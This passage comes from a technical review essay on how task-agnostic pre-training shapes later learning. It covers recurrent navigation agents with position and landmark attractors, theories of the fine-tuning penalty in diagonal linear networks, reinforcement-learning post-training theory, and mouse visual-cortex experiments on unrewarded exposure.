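Xu and Barak interpret this component as a contrast between metric tasks, in which distances and coordinates stay the same, and topological tasks, in which only the relations between landmarks stay the same. A bar across the arena does not change the reward's coordinates, so an agent that knows its own coordinates can go around the bar and still head for the right cell. A linear readout can express this simply, for example by giving "east" a higher value the further west of the reward the agent is. Stretching the arena changes the reward's coordinates but not the order of the walls. The landmark-trained agent solved the Scale task with a sequence of moves that depended on the last wall it had touched, a strategy that works in an arena of any size.

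They offer this interpretation as speculation, and one task, ScaleX, fits it badly. ScaleX stretches the arena as ScaleY does, but its coefficient is almost zero, and the position-trained network in the table got its second-best score on ScaleX. The contrast between Bar and Scale is much clearer.

Xu and Barak started all pre-training from the random network in the table, so its scores are the baseline for judging the effect of pre-training. They trained MemNet1 five times. Four of the five networks did better than the random network on Scale, scoring 0.37 to 0.65 against 0.26. Four did worse on Bar, and all five did worse on the basic task. An inductive bias that matches only some of the tasks should produce this mix of gains and losses. Position training had the opposite effect, with large gains on Bar and a loss on Scale for the network in the table.

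To combine the two kinds of memory, Xu and Barak built a modular network from a position-trained and a landmark-trained network. Each half computed its own action values. Another readout, also trained by Q-learning, estimated how reliable each half was in the current situation, and the more reliable half chose the move. The combined network scored at least 0.59 on all seven tasks, which none of the single networks did. But it had twice as many units, and Xu and Barak did not compare it with a single network of the same size or with a pair of position-trained networks. The gain fits their explanation, but some of it could come from the extra units.

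They suggest that one network has difficulty combining both functions because position needs a continuous attractor and landmarks need discrete ones. A single network could in principle hold a separate plane for each wall, but training may more easily produce one type of memory. Agmon and Burak describe a related argument from neuroscience, that several continuous attractors in one recurrent network inevitably interfere with each other. PosNet1's four approximate sheets show that some combination is possible, but it still failed on Scale.

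### How reliable the pattern is

Networks trained with the same settings differed widely. The seven PosNet1 networks scored between −0.04 and 0.79 on Bar, and the five MemNet1 networks scored between −0.94 and 0.39. One MemNet1 network behaved almost like a position-trained one, scoring 0.39 on Bar and −0.07 on Scale. Xu and Barak trained only one network for most of their other settings. Their results support a difference between the two groups, but they cannot show how large it is for a typical network or how it would change with slightly different settings.

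PosNet1 and MemNet1 also differed in more than their training target. On the random walk for PosNet1, the agent had a 20 percent chance of changing direction at each step, whereas for MemNet1 it changed direction at every step. MemNet5 had the same training objective as MemNet1 but took the smoother walk, and it scored −0.37 on Scale. The benefit of landmark training evidently depended on how the agent had moved. One possible reason is that an agent that keeps turning takes a long time to get from one wall to another, so it needs to remember the last wall for longer. An agent that moves in straighter lines meets walls more often and can manage with a memory that fades. PosNet1 also trained the input connections while MemNet1 trained only W, but this mattered less, since a landmark-trained network with trained input connections still scored 0.43 on Scale.

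Xu and Barak next asked which changes to the weights were responsible. Pre-training had increased the overall size of W in one kind of network and decreased it in the other. They generated many random networks with different overall weight sizes and found that this size shifted the balance between position and landmark memory. But the pre-trained networks encoded both far more strongly than random networks with the same overall weight size, so the arrangement of the weights mattered too.

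Xu and Barak then applied singular value decomposition to the change made by pre-training. This method writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another. A few parts accounted for most of the change. When they removed only the five largest, the networks' encoding of position and landmarks, and their performance on all tasks, approached those of the random network. They give no task scores for these altered networks. Still, this is their strongest causal evidence, because it shows that the benefit depended on a small, specific part of what pre-training had changed. It does not prove that the attractors produced the benefit, since the removed parts may also have had other effects.

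*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* traced one "trivial" form of transfer to the size of the last layer's weights. This effect cannot explain Xu and Barak's results, because they trained a new readout for every task.

### End-to-end training and the effect of the readout rule

Xu and Barak trained their end-to-end networks by deep Q-learning. The agent stored its experience in a buffer, and gradient descent on samples from the buffer adjusted all the weights. They tried both ordinary recurrent units and LSTM units. These networks scored about as well as PosNet1 on Bar and Hole, but all of them failed on the topological tasks.

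Xu and Barak write that end-to-end training on the implicit-context task eventually performed about as well as PosNet, but took about 100,000 trials instead of 10,000. Their table of scores contradicts the claim of similar performance, with 0.14 and −0.36 for the end-to-end networks and 0.78 for PosNet1. The end-to-end networks might have needed longer training than the table reflects, or only some of them might have succeeded. The tenfold difference in speed is therefore a rough figure from a few learning curves, and it leaves out the steps the agent took during pre-training.

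Much of the difference in speed on the basic task came from the readout rule. Random networks with a least-squares readout, which had no pre-training, also learned the task from far less data than the end-to-end networks. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) explains that frozen recurrent networks train quickly because their activity can be stored and reused, and error signals do not have to travel back through all the earlier time steps. With the same readout rule, pre-trained and random networks differed little on the basic task (0.91 against 0.89 for the networks in the table) but greatly on Bar. On the implicit-context task, every random network scored below zero, while PosNet1 networks reached 0.78, although some other position-trained networks also failed.

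Xu and Barak's transfer experiment avoids the problem. They froze networks they had trained end to end on one task and used least squares to train a new readout for a different task. These networks learned more slowly than the pre-trained ones, even when both the old and the new task were metric, and the difference was greatest on the implicit-context task. Since both groups used the same readout rule, the difference must come from their internal connections. This is better evidence for pre-training than the raw comparison of speed. However, the pre-trained networks also had the advantage of having explored arenas of many sizes, whereas each end-to-end network had learned a single task.

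Later work suggests that random recurrent networks are a serious baseline. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) compared frozen random networks with fully trained ones, using two common kinds of recurrent unit, GRUs and LRUs. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the effect of freezing was not confounded with a change of learning rule. When the agent had to recall one bit after a delay, frozen LRUs were perfect at delays of up to 256 steps and trained LRUs up to 512, while frozen and trained GRUs were both perfect up to 128. Across three sets of tasks, covering memory puzzles, simulated robots and simple video games, frozen GRUs achieved 89 to 95 percent of the trained networks' return and frozen LRUs achieved 95 to 111 percent.

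These frozen networks had more trainable parts around them than Xu and Barak's. Their readouts were small non-linear networks, and a trainable layer followed each frozen recurrent layer. Freezing those extra layers as well lowered the average return of the LRU agents on the memory puzzles from 0.464 to 0.392. Xu and Barak's random networks had only a linear readout, which can use position only if the network's activity already encodes it in a simple form. A more capable readout might have narrowed the gap between their random and pre-trained networks.

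Wang, He and Jin cite an earlier study in which frozen random networks failed on tasks that involve counting or accumulating evidence. An agent that tracks its position without landmarks also has to add up its steps, so pre-training on position may help most when there are no landmarks.

Xu and Barak's end-to-end networks may also have been weak. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) re-examined earlier claims that ordinary recurrent reinforcement learning does worse than specialised methods in tasks where the agent cannot see everything it needs. With careful choices of architecture and settings, their ordinary agents learned faster and performed better in the end than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. They did not test Xu and Barak's arenas, so end-to-end training may still fail in stretched ones, but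 the failure of two methods available before 2020 is weak evidence that it must.

### Pre-training by predicting wall colours

An animal exploring a maze doesn't have the labels Xu and Barak used. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, used sensory prediction instead. They built a T-shaped maze with arms leading back to the start and gave every section of wall a random colour. The agent saw the colour of the wall in each of four directions, and a network of 380 LSTM units learned to predict the colours at the next step. Halfway up the stem, the agent also heard a low tone before a left turn or a high tone before a right turn, so the network had to remember the tone to predict the colours after the turn.

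After this pre-training, individual units were active in particular parts of the maze, much like place cells in the hippocampus. Jude and Hennig describe the result as a landscape of discrete attractors, but they did not search for fixed points, and one of their tests suggests different dynamics. When they stopped the agent at the junction and kept showing it the same colours, the position encoded in the network kept moving, along the arm and back to the start. A state at a fixed point would not have moved, so the network seems at least partly to have learned a sequence of places.

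The agent then had to choose its own turns. The reward was on the left arm after a low tone and on the right arm after a high one. Unlike Xu and Barak, Jude and Hennig let Q-learning change the whole network. In some runs they also kept training it to predict the colours, by adding half the prediction error to the Q-learning error. They averaged the results over ten starting conditions and used the best exploration schedule for each method.

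| Pre-trained? | Training on the reward task | Trips through the maze needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Q-learning and colour prediction | Fewest |
| No | Q-learning alone | More than twice as many |
| No | Q-learning and colour prediction | About three times as many |
| Yes | Q-learning alone | Far more, and less likely to reach the best solution |

Pre-training helped only when the network continued to train on the prediction task during Q-learning. Otherwise, pre-trained networks learned more slowly than networks with random starting weights, a case of negative transfer. Jude and Hennig argue that Q-learning quickly overwrote the network's map of the maze, leaving it to learn from weights that were neither useful nor random. Xu and Barak had prevented this by freezing the internal connections, so their results do not show that an attractor formed in pre-training would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

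The pre-training in this experiment was self-supervised but closely related to the later task. During pre-training, the agent always turned left after the low tone and right after the high tone, the same turns that later led to the reward. The network had therefore been exposed to the correct behaviour many times before it received any reward, which may explain part of the benefit. Repeating the experiment with random turns during pre-training would show how much.

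Jude and Hennig also found an effect that depended on the training objective during reward learning, not on pre-training. After reward training, when the agent paused at the junction, the position encoded in the network swept down one arm and then the other, as researchers have observed in rats. This happened in networks trained on prediction and reward together, whether or not they had been pre-trained, but not in networks trained by Q-learning alone.

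### Inherited attractors in later work

No study appears to have directly replicated Xu and Barak's experiment, but later studies have tested parts of its explanation. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examined whether a network reuses an attractor from earlier training. Its networks were trained with correct answers supplied on short tasks, such as remembering a direction and later responding in that direction or the opposite one. The networks stored directions, which lie on a circle, in a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points that served several tasks.

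They then froze the recurrent connections and taught each network a new task by adjusting only one set of input weights. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks pre-trained on two tasks, one that required remembering and one that required responding in the opposite direction, learned it about as fast as networks pre-trained on all the other tasks. Networks pre-trained on two tasks that never required the opposite response learned much more slowly or failed. The two groups pre-trained on two tasks differed in what those tasks contained but not in how many there were, a control that Xu and Barak's comparison lacks. When Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input from the old task's to the new one's, the fixed points moved smoothly from one arrangement to the other, which suggests that the network was using the same structure for both.

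This supports the idea that inherited attractors can speed up later learning. It is weaker evidence about task-agnostic pre-training, since the earlier tasks contained the components of the new one. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) found a similar change in a new network trained on 15 tasks from the same family. When the network had to remember a stimulus, a single stable fixed point became a continuum of them. The paper's new measure of how inputs change the network's learning can locate such changes, but the paper cautions that the measure alone cannot establish that a network reuses the same structure across tasks.

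Attractors for location can also develop from reward alone. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents end to end by reinforcement learning to stop at a hidden reward zone on a track. The network received the agent's speed and, on half the trials, a cue marking the zone. Without the cue, the agent had to work out its location by adding up its movements. During movement, the network's activity was drawn toward a fixed point just ahead of its current position, and when the agent stopped without finding a reward, a line attractor held its location in memory. The researchers then fixed the two main patterns of activity at the values for a chosen location. The agent behaved as if it were there, stopping everywhere on the track when the values matched the reward zone and nowhere when they matched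 a distant place. This intervention gives more direct evidence that a network uses its internal map than Xu and Barak's correlations between encoding and scores. Since reward alone can produce an attractor, finding one in a navigating network does not show that the network was pre-trained. Pre-training can still supply an attractor earlier, or in a task where reward would not produce one.

Hawes and Nolan also rebuilt the recurrent connections from their largest singular components. Networks with five components earned more than 75 percent of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but they needed at least 224 to earn more than 99 percent. At one unfamiliar speed setting, networks with 128 components earned no rewards on trials without a cue. The smaller components corrected errors in the location estimate that arose when the speed changed. Xu and Barak showed that their networks needed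 the five largest components of the change made by pre-training. Hawes and Nolan's later results suggest that five components would not have been enough for precise navigation, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

A network can also have useful attractors without pre-training. Park and colleagues showed mathematically that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors, in which activity keeps cycling instead of settling, can also carry learning signals over arbitrarily long times, and that quasi-periodic ones avoid the fine-tuning problem. They used this result to design starting weights for recurrent networks, and these weights outperformed standard ones on tasks that required learning patterns in time.

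## A solvable model of when pre-trained features are reused

Xu and Barak showed that their navigating networks depended on structure left by pre-training, but they had to test each network to find out which tasks it would help with. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived formulas that predict this for a much simpler network. The formulas give the solution that fine-tuning selects and its expected error, depending on the starting weights and on how many features the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks share.

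### One pair of weights per feature

The model is a diagonal linear network. Like ordinary linear regression, it multiplies each input feature by a coefficient β and adds up the results. But each coefficient is built from products of weights:

β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

The w's are first-layer weights and the v's are readout weights. "Diagonal" means that each hidden unit receives only one input feature. The second pathway, marked with a minus sign, lets the network start at β = 0 without getting stuck there.

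As in the two-weight network of Das and colleagues, each weight's gradient is proportional to the weight it multiplies, so a feature with a large first-layer weight can quickly gain influence over the output. Pre-training leaves large first-layer weights on the features it used, so fine-tuning tends to fit the new data through those features before the others have grown.

Anguita and colleagues used a teacher-student setup, in which a "teacher" with known coefficients labels random inputs and a "student" network is trained to recover the coefficients. One teacher sets the pre-training task and another the fine-tuning task. In most of their analysis, a tenth of the features matter for pre-training, with coefficients of 3.16 or −3.16, and pre-training has enough data to recover them exactly. Fine-tuning has fewer examples than features, which means many sets of coefficients fit the examples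 perfectly.

Three settings determine the starting weights:

- The overall scale, c = w² + v², is the size of the weights before pre-training.
- The relative scale, λ = (w² − v²) / (w² + v²), compares the layers before pre-training. It runs from −1, when all the weight is in the readout, to 1, when it is all in the first layer.
- The readout scale, γ, is the value of every readout weight at the start of fine-tuning.

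Between the two stages, Anguita and colleagues set the first-layer weight in both pathways to the sum w⁺ + w⁻ and both readout weights to γ. This resets the network's output to zero, and only the first layer carries anything over from pre-training.

### The penalty that pre-training changes

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes gradient descent with very small steps that continues until the network fits the fine-tuning examples perfectly. Among all the sets of coefficients that fit, this procedure selects the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature with coefficient β contributes

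q(β) = (√k / 4) × [ 1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) × arcsinh(2β/√k) ]

where

√k = 2c(1 + λ) × [ 1 + √(1 + (b/c)²) ] + γ²

and b is the coefficient the feature had after pre-training. Nobody adds this penalty to the training objective. It follows from the starting weights and the way gradient descent moves them. It is the kind of explicit formula that Erhan and colleagues lacked, though for a far simpler network than theirs. A larger b makes k larger, which makes the feature cheaper to use.

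For example, let c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0. For a feature with a pre-trained coefficient of 3.16, √k is 0.002 × (1 + 3,162), or about 6.33, and the penalty for a new coefficient of 1 is 0.078. For a feature that pre-training did not use, √k is 0.002 × 2 = 0.004, and the penalty for the same coefficient is 2.95. If the two features explain the examples equally well, fine-tuning will rely almost entirely on the pre-trained one, because its penalty is about 38 times smaller. Fine-tuning will still use the other feature if it cannot fit the examples without that feature.

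### The trade-off between reuse and sparsity

The penalty also determines how many features fine-tuning uses, which differs between rich and lazy learning. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that lazy learning, which recombines features instead of changing them, keeps a network close to a linear approximation around its starting weights. Xu and Barak's frozen recurrent weights are an extreme case. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) showed that lazy linear networks learn all features in the same smooth, exponential way, while rich ones learn the most prominent features first, in S-shaped steps.

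In the lazy regime of a diagonal network, the penalty grows with the square of a coefficient. Two coefficients of 0.5 together have half the penalty of one coefficient of 1, so fine-tuning spreads its solution over many features. In the rich regime, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient, so spreading doesn't reduce it, and fine-tuning tends to find a sparse solution, in which most coefficients are zero.

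Anguita and colleagues describe each regime with two numbers. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new coefficient grows by 1 percent, so it is 1 for a fully sparse preference and 2 for no sparse preference. Pre-training dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pre-trained coefficient grows by 1 percent. It ranges from 0, when pre-training makes no difference, to −1.

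A learner that strongly favours both old features and sparse solutions would have an ℓ-order of 1 and a dependence of −1. The paper's Proposition 5.1 rules this out by showing that the two numbers always add up to at least 1. The reason is easiest to see when c and γ are close to zero, where doubling both the new and the pre-trained coefficient doubles the penalty. If doubling the pre-trained coefficient alone halves the penalty, doubling the new one alone must quadruple it, which is the lazy case.

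The table applies the formulas to a new coefficient of 1, with c = 0.001 throughout. The last two columns refer to the pre-trained feature. Only the ratio of the two penalties in each row matters, because multiplying every penalty by the same number would not change which solution has the lower penalty.

| Regime | Settings | Cost on a pre-trained feature | Cost on an unused feature | ℓ-order | Pre-training dependence |
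|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pre-training | λ = 0, γ = 0 | 0.078 | 2.95 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| Rich, depends on pre-training | λ = −0.9, γ = 0 | 0.57 | 4.11 | 1.64 | −0.64 |
| Rich, nearly independent of pre-training | λ = −0.999, γ = 0 | 2.73 | 6.41 | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| Lazy, nearly independent of pre-training | λ = 0, γ = 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 | 2.00 | −0.06 |

In the last row, the readout weights are so large that the differences in the first layer barely matter. The network then gains almost nothing from pre-training, even if the two tasks use identical features. A very large overall scale has the same effect.

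The effect of the relative scale is harder to interpret. In these examples, a strongly negative λ weakens a pre-trained feature because of the reset between the stages. With λ = −0.999, the first-layer weights on the feature end pre-training at about 1.29 in one pathway and −1.23 in the other. The reset replaces both with their sum, 0.06, which erases most of the feature. A reset that preserved the overall size of the two weights would have kept the feature just as well as with λ = 0. Anguita and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the first layer remaining comparatively small even after pre-training. That can't be the reason here, because training again preserves the difference w² − v² in each pathway, which is never larger than 0.001, so both layers end up almost equally large. The trade-off therefore follows from the shape of the penalty, but part of the relative scale's role in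 this model comes from the reset, which ordinary networks do not have.

### Tasks that share all, some or none of their features

To predict the error on new inputs, Anguita and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general. Its predictions matched simulations with 5,000 features. The best regime depended on the overlap between the tasks:

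- When the tasks used the same features, the lazy regime that depends on pre-training did best. Every inherited feature was relevant, so a preference for few features had no benefit.
- When the new task used only some of the pre-trained features, the rich regime that depends on pre-training did best. In one such case pre-training used about 500 features and the new task about 50 of them. The network had to favour the 500 and also select among them.
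- When the tasks shared no features, the rich regime that is nearly independent of pre-training did best. A preference for the old features would only have pulled the network toward irrelevant ones.

These results assume that pre-training recovered its own task perfectly. With less pre-training data, a negative relative scale could help even when the tasks shared all their features, because it let fine-tuning correct mistakes from pre-training. With very little pre-training data, the relative scale hardly mattered, since there was almost nothing to reuse.

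A designer of task-agnostic pre-training usually does not know the overlap in advance. The second case is probably the most common for broad pre-training, which produces many features, only a few of which a given task needs. Freezing the features would then work poorly when data is scarce, because a readout with a lazy bias spreads its coefficients over all of them.

### Tests on images and modular arithmetic

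Anguita and colleagues tested the three settings on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. They pre-trained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. The main text reports 50 random splits of the classes, while the appendix gives 30 random seeds per plot. They shrank the starting weights of all but the last stage to imitate a negative relative scale.

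As predicted, smaller early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, a larger overall scale reduced it, and a smaller readout scale helped at intermediate numbers of examples. However, the order among the different sizes of early layers was inconsistent, and those differences were not statistically significant.

They also looked for signs of the rich regime that depends on pre-training. In that regime, fine-tuning should reduce the number of dimensions in which the network's activity varies, and nearly all the remaining dimensions should come from pre-training. The last stage of the ResNet showed this pattern in all three settings. The benefit of small early layers also appeared with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the later task was distinguishing two classes of house-number photographs.

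Anguita and colleagues also tested small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. They pre-trained the networks on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned them on nine moduli. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that encodes the input numbers, generally gave lower error. Moduli that shared no prime factors with the pre-training moduli were noticeably harder, as expected if they require new features.

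These experiments show that the settings matter in practice, but they are weak evidence for the model's explanation. Its central prediction is that the best setting depends on feature overlap. This remains largely untested outside the model, because nobody knows which features a pair of photograph classes shares with the other 98. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity after each layer, so shrinking a layer's weights barely changes its output but makes each training step change the layer more. Small weights in the early layers could therefore help partly by making those layers learn faster.

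### Other theories of inherited features

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already derived the penalty for networks that begin pre-training with vanishingly small, balanced weights, where the ℓ-order and the pre-training dependence sum to exactly 1. They also discovered and named the nested feature selection regime, which favours a few of the pre-trained features. Their diagonal networks entered this regime only when all the weights were shrunk between pre-training and fine-tuning, while their ReLU networks entered it without shrinking. Shrinking the weights improved fine-tuning in ResNets, but both shrinking and enlarging them made it worse in Vision Transformers. The right scale evidently depends on the architecture, and the theory does not predict it.

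Lippl and Lindsey also compared pre-training with learning both tasks at once, for which they approximated the penalty by 2√(a² + β²) per feature, where a is the feature's coefficient on the other task and β is its coefficient on the main task. If a is 3.16, adding a coefficient of 1 on the main task raises this penalty by 0.31, compared with 2 for an unused feature. The increase is about 6.5 times smaller for the shared feature, against 38 times smaller in the pre-training example, so in this model pre-training favors reuse more strongly. But joint training could not benefit from features that were merely similar across tasks. In networks with rectified units, fine-tuning could rotate an old feature slightly, whereas joint training needed separate units for the two versions.

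Both theories reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, kept the pre-trained output instead, which changed the penalty. In the limit of perfectly balanced layers, the penalty on a feature unused in pre-training is |β|. The penalty on a pre-trained feature is zero if its coefficient keeps its sign, however large it becomes, and 2|β| if the sign flips. Reusing an old feature with the opposite sign is therefore penalized more than using a new one, whereas with a reset the sign makes no difference. Networks that receive a new readout for the later task, like Xu and Barak's, are closer to the reset version, and networks that keep their output layer are closer to the version without a reset.

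They also calculated how much data correct features save. Suppose the new task depends on s of d features, and pre-training missed m of them or gave them the wrong sign. If the examples have no noise and the network inherits no irrelevant features, the number of examples needed grows like s + m log d. With 10,000 features, of which 50 matter and pre-training found 45, this is about 96, compared with 510 if it had found none. Both figures leave out an unknown constant factor. Each irrelevant feature that pre-training activated adds to the number of examples needed. When the examples are noisy, stopping early recovers all the relevant features, but some irrelevant ones may stay because the penalty does not remove them.

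Dense linear networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, allow a different measure of similarity between tasks. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, represented each task by a direction in the space of inputs and measured the angle θ between the two directions. After pre-training from very small weights, such a network retains only the direction of the first task. If the features are then frozen and only the readout learns, the error on the second task is

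sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ) / (n − 2)

for n examples with noise of variance σ². More data shrinks the second term but not the first. With an angle of 30 degrees, 500 input dimensions and σ = 0.2, the error is about 0.25 after 100 examples, while a network trained from scratch has an error of 0.81. After 1,000 examples the frozen network is still at 0.25, but the one trained from scratch has reached 0.04. Pre-training that helped when data was scarce has become negative transfer. He and colleagues saw no such loss in their image experiments, where the networks were free to change all their weights.

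Tahir and colleagues also proved that common statistical distances between two datasets need not predict transfer, because transfer depends on the features the network learned. Their networks cannot show the trade-off between reuse and sparsity because, as Anguita and colleagues point out, dense linear networks with a single output have the same inductive bias in the rich and lazy regimes.

### When the second stage learns from reward

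In all these theories, both stages are supervised. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* analyses a first stage without labels. It proves that this stage helps when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones and when learning to predict from a good representation is simpler than learning the representation and the prediction together. This first stage is closer to task-agnostic pre-training, but the second stage still learns from correct answers.

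Theorem 4.1 has a deeper problem in reinforcement learning because it compares solutions that fit a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent's actions determine which examples it sees. Pre-training can therefore change the data as well as the preference among solutions. Some theories of learning from reward leave this out. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) proves that a common method for estimating values converges in the lazy regime, but the result covers evaluating a given policy, not improving one. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) derives equations for how a policy improves, including the long delay when reward is sparse, but its results concern learning rates, task difficulty and reward baselines, not pre-trained features.

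Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, isolated the effect of pre-training on the data the learner sees. Their model uses frozen features to write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it receives a reward of 1 only if the whole answer is correct. They usually started the trainable weights at zero, so pre-training affected learning only by supplying the answers that the learner tried. If the pre-trained model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/α. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts therefore needs far fewer trials than one that guesses at random among ten options for each of ten tokens, which is right once in ten billion attempts. With a reward for each correct token, the number of trials no longer grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

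Pre-training therefore has to make good actions likely enough to be tried, but it does not always do so. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) proved that a policy trained to imitate demonstrations can leave out some of the demonstrator's actions. For next-token prediction, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that a model is unlikely to cover a later task unless its training data already covers that task reasonably well.

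Reinforcement learning can also destroy good coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 4/6, and a useless one has reward 0 and probability 1/6. The average reward is 0.77, so the best response's score rises by 0.039 units and the second-best's by 0.089. The average reward increases, but the best response becomes slightly less likely. The paper constructs a case in which this continues until the best response is exponentially rare and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained policy did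 not prevent this, but it was prevented by measuring the penalty from the most recent policy and repeatedly updating that reference. The paper's positive results assume frozen pre-trained features, so they do not describe how reward would change the features themselves.

The nearest equivalent of the fine-tuning penalty comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the pre-trained policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same outputs. In one test, they pre-trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one, so there were many perfect solutions. Reinforcement learning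 caused less forgetting about clothing than supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused even less, which suggests that closeness, rather than reward itself, protected the earlier knowledge. But KL divergence compares only outputs, so two networks that behave identically have the same divergence from the original even if one reuses its pre-trained features and the other has replaced them.

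## Mice exposed to scenes without reward, and animals taught component tasks first

To see what experience changes in the brain, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*) recorded from the visual cortex of mice before and after the animals became familiar with a pair of virtual corridors. An animal's behaviour, like a network's output, does not reveal these internal changes. Some mice could earn water in the corridors, while others ran through them without reward. Most of the changes in visual cortex were the same in both groups. In a separate experiment, unrewarded exposure sped up later learning from reward, although the evidence for this is weaker.

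### Visual cortex with and without reward

Each mouse ran on a ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens showing corridors four metres long. The walls displayed pieces of large photographs, for example leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor, and in the task group water then became available in only one corridor. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation in the rewarded corridor. A second group saw the same corridors and heard the same sounds for a similar time, but they got no water there and were not thirsty. A third group ran through corridors with striped patterns (gratings).

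Each recording covered between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each neuron distinguished two corridors by

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

where μ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and σ is the spread of that activity. They counted a neuron as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. A neuron with averages of 1.2 and 0.8 and a spread of 1 in both corridors has a d′ of 0.4, so it qualifies even though its activity in the two corridors overlaps a lot.

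The share of selective neurons in the medial visual areas, toward the midline of the brain, rose in the task group (P = 0.007) and the unrewarded group (P = 0.0003), but not detectably in the gratings group (P = 0.32). P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. There were four task mice, nine unrewarded mice and only three gratings mice, so the lack of a detectable change in the gratings group is weak evidence by itself.

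To test whether the neurons were responding to the look of the walls or to the mouse's position, the team built new corridors from other parts of the same photographs. Neurons that fired in a certain order along the first leaf corridor fired in an unrelated order along the second, which suggests that they were responding to visual features rather than position. Leaves and circles already evoked different activity in mice that had seen neither, so experience refined a distinction that the cortex could already make.

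A finer distinction, between two leaf patterns, gives better evidence that reward was unnecessary. Both groups of mice regularly experienced the second leaf corridor, without water. The task mice had a reason to tell it from the first, and they eventually stopped licking in it. The unrewarded mice had no such reason, but in both groups many more medial neurons came to distinguish the two patterns than in inexperienced mice.

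One signal did depend on the task. In the anterior visual areas of the task mice, some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just as licking increased, so it probably reflected expectation of reward rather than licking. The share of these neurons rose with training in the task group (P = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded group (P = 0.71).

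The result resembles Xu and Barak's two-stage design, in which pre-training shaped the internal activity and reward shaped only the readout. In the task mice, however, the medial areas could still change during learning. Exposure and reward produced similar changes there, but this does not show that learning from reward would leave an existing representation unchanged.

### Ten days of exposure, then five days of reward

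Zhong and colleagues next tested whether exposure helps with a later task, using 23 new mice. Eleven spent ten days running through two textured corridors without reward, seven did the same with gratings, and five had no exposure to virtual corridors. All 23 then trained for five days in two textured corridors, one of which gave water. On the first day water came automatically, and from the second day a mouse had to lick in the second half of the corridor to get it.

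The team scored each mouse by how much its licking differed between the two corridors. All three groups discriminated well by the fifth day, so exposure affected how fast the mice learned but not their final performance. The table gives the P values for each pair of groups.

| Training day | Textures against no exposure | Textures against gratings | Gratings against no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
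| 1 (automatic water) | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The gratings group controls for effects of the ten days, such as getting used to the screens, that don't depend on the pictures on the walls. On the first day, both exposed groups did better than the unexposed group but did not differ from each other, so familiarity with the virtual corridors may explain that day's advantage. The mice that had seen the textures did better than the gratings mice only on the second day.

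The behavioural evidence that the content of exposure mattered therefore comes from a single comparison, between eleven mice and seven (P = 0.035). Zhong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If the groups do not differ, five independent tests will produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. The recordings make the effect more believable, because exposure to gratings had not changed the cortical response to textures either. But the 23 mice in the behavioural test had no window for recording, so the study cannot link an individual animal's faster learning to a change in its cortex.

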